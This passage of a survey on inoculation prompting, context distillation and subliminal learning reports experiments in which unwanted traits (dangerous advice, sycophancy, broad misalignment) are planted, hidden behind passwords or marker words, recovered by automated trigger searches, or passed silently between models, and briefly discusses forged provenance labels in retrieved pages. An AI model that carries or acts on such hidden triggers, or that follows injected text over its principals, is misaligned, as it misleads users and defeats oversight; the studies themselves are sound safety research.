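|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, self-introduction | 69.2, 99.5 | 47.1, 93.6 | 22.9, 95.4 |
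| Capital letters, French | 83.0, 32.0 | 11.5, 52.9 | 4.7, 71.2 |
| Poetic style, stating confidence | 67.4, 83.4 | 16.4, 67.9 | 11.4, 81.0 |
| Dangerous sports advice, history | 81.8, 84.1 | 58.3, 76.7 | 22.5, 83.0 |
| Harmful financial advice, technical terms | 89.9, 89.6 | 76.7, 87.9 | 17.4, 80.1 |
| Dangerous medical advice, conditional guidance | 94.7, 84.7 | 73.3, 82.9 | 22.9, 90.2 |

Plain inoculation did much worse on harmful advice than one might expect from the early results. Stratified inoculation reduced the unwanted trait in every case, to within ten points of the original model's level. It also preserved the wanted trait better than plain inoculation in five of six cases. The extra copies of good examples are only part of the reason, since plain inoculation with the same copies did less well than stratified inoculation.

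Examples under the neutral prompts must be good, because putting bad answers there raised the unwanted trait considerably. Putting good answers under the inoculation prompt did little harm, so a developer who is unsure about an example should use that prompt for it.

After stratified inoculation, anyone can still elicit the trait by asking for it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced this effect by replacing up to half of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with good ones. The trait then appeared under that prompt roughly in proportion to the share of bad answers left, as we would expect from the training loss.

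They also trained the model to misbehave only when the instruction included a made-up word as a password, which a developer could then delete from users' messages. In their tests, wrong passwords and altered spellings brought out much less of the trait than the right password did. Africa and Holmes found the password less secure. On sports and financial advice, variants such as the password in capitals or brackets made the model's answers 14 to 55 points out of 100 more dangerous than the original model's.

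### Marker words that users cannot type

Africa and Holmes replace the English instruction with a word that does not exist in any language. Their method has three steps:

1. **Teach the word.** They add a new token to the model's vocabulary and train only the vectors that represent it, using about a thousand pairs of reckless and safe answers to the same requests. The model learns, for instance, to name the reckless answer with the new word.
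2. **Inoculate with it.** They fine-tune the model with the new word as the entire system prompt on the bad examples, and add good examples under other prompts, as in stratified inoculation.
3. **Remove it.** They delete the word's vectors before release. If a user types the word, the model receives only ordinary characters.

They compared this with other methods on three models of 27 to 32 billion weights, using reckless advice about extreme sports as the unwanted trait and historical background as the wanted one. The trigger rate is the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions when a user types the English instruction or something close to it. Leakage is the average danger of sports advice, out of 100, under prompts that do not ask for recklessness. Retention is the share of sports answers that include some history. Qwen3.6-27B gave these results:

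| Method | Trigger rate | Leakage | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 54.2% | 88.7 | 89.7% |
| Plain inoculation | 43.9% | 28.5 | 19.3% |
| Stratified inoculation | 32.1% | 13.7 | 96.2% |
| Stratified, with a password | 4.0% | 12.9 | 97.0% |
| Marker word | 0.1% | 11.9 | 98.5% |

Plain inoculation reduced leakage, but the model also stopped giving the historical background it had learned. Stratified inoculation solved that problem but left a strong trigger. The marker word removed the trigger too. Its trigger rate was also low on the other two models, at 5.6% for Gemma and 1.0% for OLMo. Retention with the marker word was high on Gemma. On OLMo, it was about the same as with stratified inoculation for sports but clearly lower for financial and medical advice.

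The bad behaviour is still in the model, and it returned when Africa and Holmes put the word's vectors back. They see this as an advantage because a developer might want to keep a dangerous skill available to trusted users. But someone else might find another way to trigger the behaviour. An automated search with access to the protected models' weights found strange strings of text that produced believable but dangerous sports advice in 71% of Gemma's answers, 42% of OLMo's and only 4% of Qwen's.

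The word's meaning matters as well as its secrecy. In a control experiment, Africa and Holmes skipped the first step and started the new token as a copy of the word "thing". Typing "thing" then brought the bad behaviour back on Qwen and Gemma almost as strongly as the token did.

The method failed on two other problems. Models trained with a marker word still harassed people when told to be mean, and they agreed with users' wrong answers more often than models trained with stratified inoculation. A secret word can stop users from eliciting a trait, but it can't help when the model shows the trait unprompted. On Qwen, the rate of unrequested agreement was 27.4% with a marker word, 17.7% with stratified inoculation and 29.8% with no inoculation.

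O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used documents to teach a model the meaning of a marker word. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained a model with 120 billion parameters on 300 million tokens of text about AI systems that behave badly in a special "quarantine" mode and well outside it. They later fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with a system prompt that placed it in that mode.

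On a plain test, this reduced risky advice from 49% to 21% of answers and broader misalignment from 41% to 17%. A model that saw the same system prompts without the documents showed no improvement. Documents that explain a frame can therefore change what the model later learns from text in that frame. But plain inoculation reduced risky advice further and preserved wanted traits better. The results did not carry over reliably to smaller and larger models in the same family, and prompts similar to those in training brought back some of the misalignment.

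### Training the model to ignore the restored instruction

A developer who has used an inoculation prompt knows at least one cue that may bring the unwanted behaviour back, and can train against it. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, start from an inoculated model and collect its answers to ordinary prompts, which are mostly well behaved. They then add the inoculation instruction to those prompts and fine-tune the model to give the same answers. This is close to the reverse of context distillation, because the model learns to behave with the instruction as it did without it.

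They tried this on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, inoculating each one while training it on narrow harmful datasets. Misalignment fell to near zero with the instruction restored and stayed near zero without it. It also fell under paraphrases and indirect requests that the training had not included. Each evaluation used eight questions with five answers to each, so it could easily have missed a misalignment rate of a few per cent in any one model.

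Consistency training relies on the model's own answers being good. If the model's ordinary behaviour had become partly misaligned, the training would reinforce that. It also might not work on cues as remote as a request to be truth-seeking, although Gautam and colleagues did test some generic system prompts. Africa and Holmes did not include consistency training in their comparison, so it is unclear whether it preserves wanted traits as well as a marker word does. The two could also be combined, with a marker word during training and consistency training afterwards on any English prompts that still have an effect.

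## Instructions moved from the prompt into the weights

Unlike inoculation prompting, context distillation aims to preserve an instruction's effect after the developer removes the instruction from the prompt.

### Context distillation

A model answers a set of questions with an instruction in its prompt. The developer then deletes the instruction and trains a copy of the model on the questions and answers. Researchers call the prompted model the teacher and the copy the student.

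Suppose the instruction is "Give temperatures in Celsius" and the question is how hot an oven should be for a cake. The teacher answers "175 °C", though without the instruction it would have said "350 °F". The student trains on the bare question followed by "175 °C". With $c$ for the context, $x$ for the question and $\theta_0$ for the original weights, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

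$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid c, x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they match. If the teacher gives Celsius a probability of 0.95 and the student gives it 0.10, with Fahrenheit taking the rest, the divergence is about 2.0. The gradient on the score for Celsius then has a strength of 0.85, the difference between the two probabilities. It raises the score and shrinks as the student approaches 0.95. Ordinary training on the teacher's sampled answers has the same goal. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that its expected loss is this divergence plus a constant.

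Training on a false article with a warning teaches the model to predict the article's words, whereas context distillation trains a student model to reproduce the answers a teacher model gives after reading the context. If the false cake article and its warning are in the teacher's prompt and the teacher answers 350 °F, the student learns to answer 350 °F. In principle, this carries the warning's effect into the weights, as long as the teacher's answers reflect the warning. However, the experiments below distilled instructions and plain documents, so they don't test this use.

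The method goes back to Amanda Askell and colleagues (2021) and Charlie Snell and colleagues (2022), who trained the student on answers written by the teacher. A student trained this way learns to continue the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), Ye, Dong and colleagues instead have the student write each answer without the instruction in its prompt. The teacher, which has the instruction, then supplies the target probabilities at every token.

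### How much of the prompted behaviour survives

Ye and colleagues distilled a system prompt for answering medical exam questions into three small models, with these percentages of correct answers:

| Model | No prompt | With the prompt | Distilled from the teacher's answers | Distilled on the student's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
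| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |

The students did better than the prompted model they were imitating, but they had also trained on many medical questions and the prompted model had not. The result therefore doesn't show that weights hold an instruction better than a prompt does. Ye and colleagues give a similar explanation for their results in mathematics and text games. In those experiments they also kept the version of the student with the highest test accuracy, which favours the trained models.

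Training on the student's own answers can work poorly when the student never behaves as the instruction asks. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, selected mathematics problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts, then gave the teacher helpful notes on them. Training on the teacher's answers improved the student substantially, while training on the student's own answers barely helped. On problems that the student already solved more than 60% of the time, training on its own answers worked better.

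They traced the difficulty with invented facts, such as "Sne's coach is Cour", to having the student write its own answers. The student learned 4-token answers first, then those of 8, 16 and 32 tokens, because the teacher can show what follows a correct beginning only after the student has produced that beginning. When the teacher wrote the answers, the student learned all four lengths quickly.

Distillation loses more of the benefit of a document than of an instruction. In *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) distilled each document into its own LoRA adapter and tested Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. The model scored 85.4 out of 100 with the right document in its prompt, 57.0 with the right adapter attached and 22.0 with neither, so distillation kept a little over half of the document's benefit. One likely reason is that an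 instruction changes every answer in much the same way, while a document contains many separate facts, each of which needs its own training questions.

The adapters also made the model worse at unrelated questions, lowering its accuracy on a common-sense test from 85.2% to 72.4%. Zheng and colleagues reduced the damage by detaching the adapter whenever the model's confidence in the first word of its answer was low. In a smaller model, this raised accuracy from 37.3% to 45.6%, close to the original 47.8%.

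### Reading a rule and practising it

Training the model on the text of the instruction, without a teacher, would reward it for predicting the words "Give temperatures in Celsius", which it can do perfectly while still answering in Fahrenheit. Distillation trains the student on the behaviour itself, without showing it the instruction.

Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, studied the difference with short Python functions that had invented names. For a function with code $s$, named in a context $c_s$, they distinguish two losses:

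$$L_{\text{read}} = -\log p_\theta(s \mid c_s), \qquad L_{\text{practise}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid c_s, x)$$

The first scores the code itself, and the second scores the output $y$ for an input $x$. They found that lowering the first does not by itself teach a model to run the function.

Training on a function's code became useful when the model also trained on worked examples of other functions. In one version, the model first trained on both the code and worked examples for one set of functions, then on the code alone for a new set. In another, it first trained on the code for every function, then on worked examples for some of them. With this kind of curriculum, Qwen3-14B learned a function from its code about as well as from 100 worked examples, but it was still less reliable than a model with the code in its prompt.

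Cook and colleagues suggest that the practice makes a gradient step on new code also move the model towards running that code. This is the same kind of implicit meta-learning that made source tags matter in earlier experiments. The false documents with warnings gave the model no comparable practice in applying a warning. Li and colleagues also put reading before practice when they trained models on documents about a specification.

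### Number sequences from a model that likes owls

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher model's preference from text unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher that it loved owls, had it continue lists of random numbers, and removed any output that referred to the trait. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a student trained on the remaining numbers named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did.

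A teacher model with "You love owls" in its prompt answers questions with number sequences. The researchers then remove the instruction and train a student model on the answers. Hu and colleagues observe that this is context distillation with questions unrelated to the instruction. Surprisingly, the number sequences carry enough of the instruction for the student to acquire the preference for owls.

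Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 sequences per student. They also trained control students on sequences from a teacher without the prompt. The effect was strong in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Even in Qwen, the students trained for elephants, dogs and tigers named their target animal less often than the control did. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports a separate experiment on Qwen in which the student chose cats 91.1% of the time, compared with 2.9% for the control.

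The preference is hard to find by looking at the numbers. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the teacher's sequences from the control's, and it scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50.

Hu and colleagues tried to recover the hidden instruction in two ways. In the first, they gave GPT-5.4-mini examples of the sequences in its prompt and had it propose system prompts that might have produced them, with feedback on how well its earlier proposals had predicted the data. None of its 20 final prompts named the animal. In the second, they kept Qwen's weights fixed and used gradient descent to adjust a set of vectors that stood in for the system prompt. They then had Qwen put these vectors into words, and 18 of the 20 resulting prompts named the animal.

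The preference could therefore be extracted from the gradient without changing any weights, while GPT-5.4-mini did not find it by reading the examples. But GPT-5.4-mini is a different model from Qwen and had a different task. A closer comparison with fine-tuning would be to put the sequences in Qwen's prompt and ask for its favourite animal.

### Why the starting model matters

The theoretical argument concerns a teacher and student that start from the same weights, $\theta_0$. Suppose a small change $\Delta$ to the teacher's weights gives it the preference. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the number prompts respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then shift by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one gradient step towards those outputs under a squared loss, its weights change by $\alpha J^\top J \Delta$. The overlap between this change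 and the teacher's is

$$\Delta^\top(\alpha J^\top J\Delta) = \alpha \lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step moves the student along the teacher's change whenever that change shows up in the outputs, and never against it, whatever the prompts are about.

In a simple example, the teacher and student start as copies of a model with two weights, both zero. The sum of the weights determines the model's output on number prompts, and the second weight alone determines its preference for owls. If the teacher's second weight rises to 0.2, its number output also rises to 0.2. The student is trained only on that output. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step raises each of its weights by 0.1. Its number output now matches the teacher's, and it has gained half the teacher's preference for owls. If the student were an unrelated model, its second weight might have nothing to do with owls, and then the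 same training would not transfer the preference.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that the proof covers only the first step, near the shared starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tracked a small digit-recognition network over many steps. The gradient for imitating the teacher was positively aligned with the gradient for recognising digits on 78% of steps. The average cosine between them was only 0.0075, but the student still reached 55% accuracy on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

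The proof also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but prompting doesn't change them. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that covers prompted teachers. They found that "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, shifting its activations in roughly the same direction for every question. Fine-tuning gave the student a similar shift. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the preference barely transferred, even though the instruction was still in the prompt. Preferences also did not transfer for animals whose vectors could not change the original model's preference, such as frogs and giraffes.

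This helps explain how a prompt can leave a lasting change. Fine-tuning can learn a shift once if it is nearly the same for every query, whereas the implicit weight update that exactly reproduces a prompt is different for each query. The vector also affects the numbers in model-specific ways. When Blank and colleagues steered OLMo with its own vector for a preference, OLMo became worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

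The effect also depends on details of training. Blank and colleagues saw it only with low-rank adapters, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that it disappears under full fine-tuning. It also weakened or vanished when the system prompt at test time differed from the one in training. However, the forum post *subliminal learning happens at every rank* reports the effect in high-rank adapters too, if the data contain more distinct sequences. Hu and colleagues trained only the vectors that represent input tokens and produced the effect in Llama models that had seemed immune. So a model that shows no effect under the standard training recipe may still show it under another.

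Some hidden traits can also pass between models that don't share a starting model. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks of harm to people and another to avoid them. Each copy then wrote correct answers to ordinary science questions, and the researchers trained models from other families on those answers. Granite models trained on the cautious copy's answers avoided harm in 52% of test scenarios, compared with 28% for those trained on the other copy's. Masking the roughly 2% of tokens where the two copies would have chosen different words cut this gap from 23.5 points to 9.5. Reasoning in English gives a model more ways to express a disposition than a list of numbers does, which may be why the disposition can pass between model families.

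### Paraphrases that contradict the preference

Gisler and colleagues tested whether the meaning of the training text can block the transfer. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal, then had it paraphrase sentences faithfully. A second model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning. They trained students on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared them with students of a teacher that had no such instruction:

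| Animal | Paraphrases of unrelated sentences | Paraphrases of sentences against the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |

One of the sentences was "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." Training on paraphrases of such sentences increased students' preference for dolphins about as much as training on sentences about software or microscopes did. The effect was small for wolves and elephants and not statistically significant for owls.

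Hostile content had little effect of its own. When the teacher paraphrased the same sentences without an instruction, the paraphrases did not lower the student's preference for dolphins either. This may be because each prompt contained the original sentence and the loss covered only the paraphrase, so the student could already predict most of the meaning. It still had to learn the teacher's choice of words, which could reflect the teacher's preference. Training on the hostile sentences as plain documents would be a harder test of whether meaning can counteract the teacher's influence.

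### Writing a prompt's effect into the weights by hand

In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (November 2026), Skianis and Likas moved the effect of a prompt into a model's weights without gradient training. They gave a frontier model 16 examples of a simple task, such as finding antonyms or adding seven, and access to the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The frontier model could run the small model up to 50 times and overwrite any weight, but could not compute gradients. They wanted the small model to do the task with no examples in its prompt.

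| Method | Accuracy, finished runs | Accuracy, all runs | Share of weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 examples in the prompt | 89.3% | 89.3% | None |
| Context distillation | 88.0% | 88.0% | Nearly all |
| Edited by Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 0.002% |
| Edited by Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.5% | 0.88% |
| Edited by GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 92.6% | 0.11% |
| Edited by Gemini 4 Argon | 93.0% | 87.6% | 0.08% |

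Without examples or edits, the small model scored 0.3%. The editors had an advantage over context distillation because they knew the tasks and often wrote extra examples. When limited to the 16 examples, the three tested editors scored between 79.5% and 85.8%.

In most runs, the editor measured the average shift that the examples caused in the small model's activations and wrote it into the weights. The most compact edits used a few hidden units, with input weights set to detect the format of the test prompt and output weights set to add the shift whenever a unit fired. A scripted edit based on the implicit weight update of Dherin and colleagues averaged only 13%, though Skianis and Likas say a better implementation might do more.

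The edits depended heavily on the wording of the test prompts. When the prompts changed from "Input" and "Output" to a question and an answer, accuracy after Fable's edits fell to 13%, while the model with examples in its prompt still scored 89%. Telling an editor about four wordings in advance raised average accuracy across them from 32% to 78%, but these edits scored 20.9% on five other wordings. The fine-tuned models did about as badly on those five, at 17.1% to 29.8%. The prompted model scored 79.9%, helped by examples that also used the new wording.

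## What the cases have in common

One explanation covers most of these results. In a prompt, a frame changes how the model uses the text beside it. In training, a frame matters only if it changes the model's errors in predicting the words that follow, or lets the model tie what it learns to the frame. "This article is false" barely changes those errors, while an instruction to state the falsehood changes them a great deal.

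The part about prompts is less disputed. As Liu and colleagues point out, a worked example in a prompt shows a possible way of answering, a document contains claims to evaluate, and a tool's output gives information about something outside the conversation. The framing can affect which of these roles the model gives the text.

### A two-parameter illustration

The part about training is easier to see with numbers. The ones below are invented, and a real network has billions of weights where this illustration has two. Suppose that the log-odds the model gives to a false claim are

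$$\text{log-odds} = b + cf$$

Here $b$ applies in every context, while $c$ applies only when the frame is present. The number $f$ measures how strongly the frame registers in the model's activations, from 0 when the frame is absent to 1 when it is present and clear.

At first the model gives the claim a probability of 1% with or without the frame, so $b = -4.6$ and $c = 0$. A developer then trains it on framed documents until the probability under the frame is 90%, a rise of 6.8 in log-odds. If $p$ is the current probability, the gradient pushes $b$ up with a strength of $1-p$ and $c$ with a strength of $(1-p)f$. With equal step sizes, $c$ moves $f$ times as far as $b$, and $b$ supplies this share of the rise:

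$$\frac{1}{1+f^2}$$

If the frame is clear, $b$ takes half of the rise, and belief without the frame goes from 1% to about 23%. If the network represents the frame weakly, with $f = 0.5$, $b$ takes 80% of the rise, and belief without the frame reaches about 70%.

An instruction that asks for the claim is different, because $c$ is already large before training. If the instruction alone makes the claim 90% likely, training does not raise $c$ further, so $b$ does not move.

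Protection is weaker when the developer rotates several frames. With three equally common prompts, each with its own $c$, every example moves $b$ but only a third of the examples move any one $c$, so the general parameter $b$ accounts for three-quarters of the rise.

| Frame during training | Rise still needed | Share taken by $b$ | Belief without the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | All | 90% |
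| Weak ($f = 0.5$) | 6.8 | 80% | 70% |
| Three clear frames in rotation | 6.8 | 75% | 62% |
| One clear frame | 6.8 | 50% | 23% |
| Instruction that makes the claim 50% likely | 2.2 | 50% | 3% |
| Instruction that makes the claim 90% likely | 0 | – | 1% |

So far the training data contains nothing about how to answer without the frame. Suppose the developer adds unframed examples that give the true answer. Because $f = 0$ in these examples, they change only $b$. Training on them until belief without the frame returns to 1% lowers $b$ from −1.2 to −4.6. This also lowers belief under the frame to 23%, so further training on the framed examples raises it again, but the gap is now half as large. If the developer keeps alternating between the two kinds of example, belief without the frame after each framed round falls from 23% to 5% to 2%, while $c$ climbs towards 6.8.

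The large $c$ is itself a risk, because a new prompt that half resembles the frame ($f = 0.5$) brings belief back to 23%. An opposite instruction that shares most of the words might have $f = 0.8$, which gives 70%. Adding examples that pair the opposite instruction with the true answer would help, and Dymkiewicz and colleagues include such examples in stratified inoculation. Keeping belief at 1% when $f = 0.8$ and 90% when $f = 1$ requires $c = 34$ and $b = -32$. With those values, a half-similar prompt has no noticeable effect.

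Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give a more general version of the argument about instructions. They consider training that rewards preferred answers and penalises the model for moving far from its original probabilities, $\pi_0$. If the reward is a sum of separate traits, the best model satisfies

$$\log \pi^\star(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log s_i(x,y) + K(x)$$

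where $s_i$ scores how far answer $y$ shows trait $i$, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $K$ does not depend on the answer. A prompt that asks for a trait raises $\log \pi_0$ for answers that show it, and the weights have to supply only the remainder. If the data call for evil answers to become 300 times as likely, relative to other answers, and the prompt makes them 100 times as likely, a factor of 3 remains.

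Bhalla and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by planting traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of the training prompts. Inoculation substantially reduced the traits, as did steering the activations or subtracting a trait score from the reward. These results support the general idea, but the derivation doesn't specify how much of the remainder the model ties to the prompt.

### Sorting the cases

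| Case | What the illustration implies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation with an instruction that brings out the trait | Little is left for $b$ to learn | Fits |
| One inoculation prompt compared with three | $b$ takes more of the rise with three | Fits |
| Bad behaviour that returns under similar prompts | $c$ is still there after training | Fits |
| Good examples under other prompts | $b$ falls | Fits |
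| Context distillation | The student has no frame, so $b$ takes everything | Fits |
| Warnings on plausible and egregious falsehoods | Some effect on both, less on the plausible ones | Open |
| Instruction to pretend, in chats and in documents | Depends on how far it raises the false statements | Open |
| Source tags with a track record | No difference between the tags | Open |
| Insecure code for a teaching purpose | Nothing about unrelated questions | Open |
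| Fixed neutral sentences in training | Considerable protection | Against |
| Less misalignment from more insecure code | Impossible | Against |

Tan and colleagues trained a model on Spanish answers in capitals, with an instruction to speak Spanish. They found that, under a neutral prompt, English answers in capitals soon became very likely, while the probability of Spanish answers in ordinary letters levelled off early. This supports the cases that fit, because $b$ should behave this way when the instruction already accounts for the Spanish.

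Rotating the prompts also weakened inoculation. Grant and colleagues trained a model on sycophantic answers and then scored its sycophancy out of 100. It scored 94.1 without inoculation, 41.1 with three inoculation prompts in rotation, and 5.6 on average with a single prompt. The researchers also came close to measuring $b$ for the evil trait. Ordinary training moved the model's activations by 5.7 units along the "evil" direction, and inoculated training by 2.2.

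Even ordinary training contributes to $c$. Dubiński and colleagues report that in the original work on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on standard questions and 65% when the prompts evoked coding, a difference of 2.0 in log-odds. When they made helpful chats a tenth of the training data, the rate was 25.0% with a coding cue and at most 0.4% without one, a difference of at least 4.4. The chats reduced the general tendency much more than the response to the cue, though the cues in the two experiments were not identical.

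The illustration can also explain why the meaningless tag that Slocum and colleagues put on their false documents affected how often the model mentioned a fact more than whether it believed the fact. The ordinary web pages in the same training data have no tag and don't mention the fact, so they lower $b$ for mentioning it. Few of them contain a correct answer to the question, so they do little to lower $b$ for believing it.

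For warnings on false documents, the illustration gets the direction right. A claim that starts at 20% needs a smaller rise than one that starts at 1%, so the frame has less of a rise to account for. In the illustration, a clear warning leaves belief at 60% for the more plausible claim and 23% for the other. Slocum and colleagues found that warnings had a smaller effect than this on plausible facts. With a weakly represented warning, the figures are 82% and 70%, which is closer, but nobody has measured $f$ for a warning, and it is easy to get a good fit with a free parameter.

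The instruction to pretend may have worked less well in documents because it raised the probability of the false statements less in that format. Researchers could check this before training by measuring the loss on the false statements with and without the instruction, in both formats. The same check would be useful for inoculation, since instructions do not always elicit the behavior they describe. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts meant to elicit bad advice or broad misalignment often failed, perhaps because the original model refuses harmful requests. The best of ten rewordings used the phrase "a villainous and wicked advisor".

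The illustration can't fully explain the results with source tags. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found nearly the same training loss with either tag, so $b$ should rise equally for both. If a definition and the questions about it share a single $b$, the illustration can't represent the difference in the answers. It has a similar gap for the teaching-purpose control, whose main effect was on questions unrelated to code, and for the reversal curse, which Lampinen and colleagues studied without any frames. The illustration covers how the model divides a change between $b$ and $c$, but not how far the change carries over to other questions.

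Neutral sentences are a more serious problem for the illustration. It treats them like any other clear frame, so one fixed neutral sentence should reduce belief from 90% to 23%, but in Grant and colleagues' experiments, such sentences left at least 95% of the evil trait in place.

One could repair this by counting everything else that training and testing have in common, such as the chat format and the default system prompt. If nine such features each take as much of the rise as $b$ does, a neutral sentence takes only one-eleventh, and belief is still 83% without it. This would also explain why most of the remaining evil behaviour disappeared when Grant and colleagues changed the system prompt at test time. But the repair nearly removes the difference between one prompt and three, unless prompts that ask for a trait register much more strongly than neutral ones. They may well do so, but this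 again depends on an unmeasured $f$.

Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment under a coding cue rose on average with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it peaked and then fell. On a question offering the model one wish, the drop was larger than the variation between training runs. The two-parameter illustration also can't explain such drops, because in it more bad examples never lead to less bad behaviour.

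### Rival explanations

Slocum and colleagues offer a rival explanation for the instruction to pretend, in which the model role-plays and a separate role absorbs the update. If so, a frame should protect only if it puts the model in a role, and the behaviour should return whenever a prompt evokes that role, however the prompt is worded. This fits the experiments on false documents but does not explain the source tags. Krasheninnikov and colleagues reproduced the tags' effect in a small language model trained from scratch on lists of numbers, and in an image classifier, neither of which has a character to play.

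The role explanation is compatible with the illustration if $f$ measures how strongly a prompt evokes the role. They lead to different predictions when a prompt has similar words but the opposite meaning. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" should not evoke the role of an unexpected character, yet it brought back the Hitler persona. Similarly, when O'Brien and colleagues negated the prompt containing their special "quarantine" token, the model often still gave misaligned answers, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. In these experiments, the behaviour seems to have depended more on the prompt's words than on their meaning.

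Another possibility is that training approximates Bayesian learning, but badly. Suppose articles labelled false are ten times as likely to make a claim if it is untrue. A Bayesian learner who gave a claim a 20% chance of being true would lower that to 2.4% after reading one such article. Training on thousands of them instead made models believe plausible claims, so the approximation would have to be very poor.

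Results from Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest one way the approximation might fail. Their model trained on users' real flight choices encoded beliefs about those users in its activations, but its recommendations did not fully use them. A model trained on documents with warnings that they are false might likewise retain that information but not use it in its answers. Still, "badly" could describe almost any result unless the theory specifies where the approximation fails.

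The simplest rival explanation is that the test removes the frame. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) examined seven inoculation experiments. They found that even an arbitrary fixed prompt in training can keep a trait from appearing when that prompt is absent, and that rephrasing the prompt from example to example reduces the effect. They warn that researchers can mistake this change of context for a real difference in what the model learned. In the illustration, the effect of the change of context is the part of the rise that goes to $c$. If it were the whole explanation, models trained on warned documents would show little belief in the claims once the warning was removed.

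The explanations make different predictions in three cases that researchers have tested:

| Explanation | Fixed neutral sentence in training | Similar words with the opposite meaning at test | Warning on a plausible false document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split between $b$ and $c$ | Protects in part | Behaviour returns | Belief somewhat weaker |
| A role absorbs the update | No protection | No return | No effect |
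| Approximate Bayesian learning | No protection | No return | Belief much weaker |
| The test removes the frame | Protects strongly | Returns if similar enough | Belief much weaker |
| **Observed** | Protects in some experiments, hardly at all in others | Behaviour often returns | Little or no effect |

No explanation matches every column. The split between $b$ and $c$ is the best starting point because it covers the most cases and can include the removal of the frame. The role explanation fits false documents better, and may describe what large chat models tie their learning to when an instruction assigns them a role. Grant and colleagues, who tested the mechanism most directly, also consider a full account of inoculation an open problem.

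One inexpensive experiment would help distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could take the models that Slocum and colleagues trained on warned documents, put the warning back in the prompt and ask about the claim again. If the models have tied the claim to the warning, they should believe the claim more with the warning than without it. If the warning lowers their belief, they can still use its meaning in a prompt, even though it did little to stop them from learning the claim in training.

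## Which safety measures belong in the prompt and which in training data

A developer who wants a model to treat some text with caution can label the text in the prompt, train the model to respect such labels, or change the training text. The evidence mostly favours putting facts about a particular document beside it in the prompt, and using training to teach the general habit of acting on such facts.

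### Labels on retrieved documents

Many assistants use retrieval, in which a program searches a store of documents and copies relevant passages into the prompt. A provenance label states where a passage came from and can add that a fact-checker rejected it. Such a label can immediately affect how the model uses a new document, whereas the source tags of Krasheninnikov and colleagues needed a track record in training to have an effect.

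The label's position in the prompt probably matters too. Liu and colleagues stopped Gemini from imitating harmful text by marking the text as untrusted in a system message. A label inside the passage is easier to forge, since anyone can write "verified by fact-checkers" on a web page, so the application should write the label itself and keep it outside the passage. This recommendation is an inference, because they tested harmful advice, not false claims.

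Even a well-placed label can fail. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim could outweigh a better source, which suggests removing duplicates from the search results. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that models often repeated a dubious document when they had no other, but did much better when a reliable document contradicted it. Their experiments directly support retrieving the fact-check along with the article.

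### Rules for a single deployment

A rule for one deployment, such as an online shop's ban on discussing supplier prices, also belongs in the prompt. The shop can change the rule immediately, and the rule doesn't affect anyone else who uses the model. Context distillation could move it into an adapter, but the shop would have to retrain the adapter whenever the rule changed. However, a user or a web page the model retrieves can contradict a prompted rule.

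Developers therefore train models to rank instructions by source. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's version, which puts system messages first, then developer messages, user messages and the output of tools. Let $B_{i-1}$ be the set of answers that the higher-ranked sources allow, and $C_i$ the set that satisfies the next source. The model should then choose from

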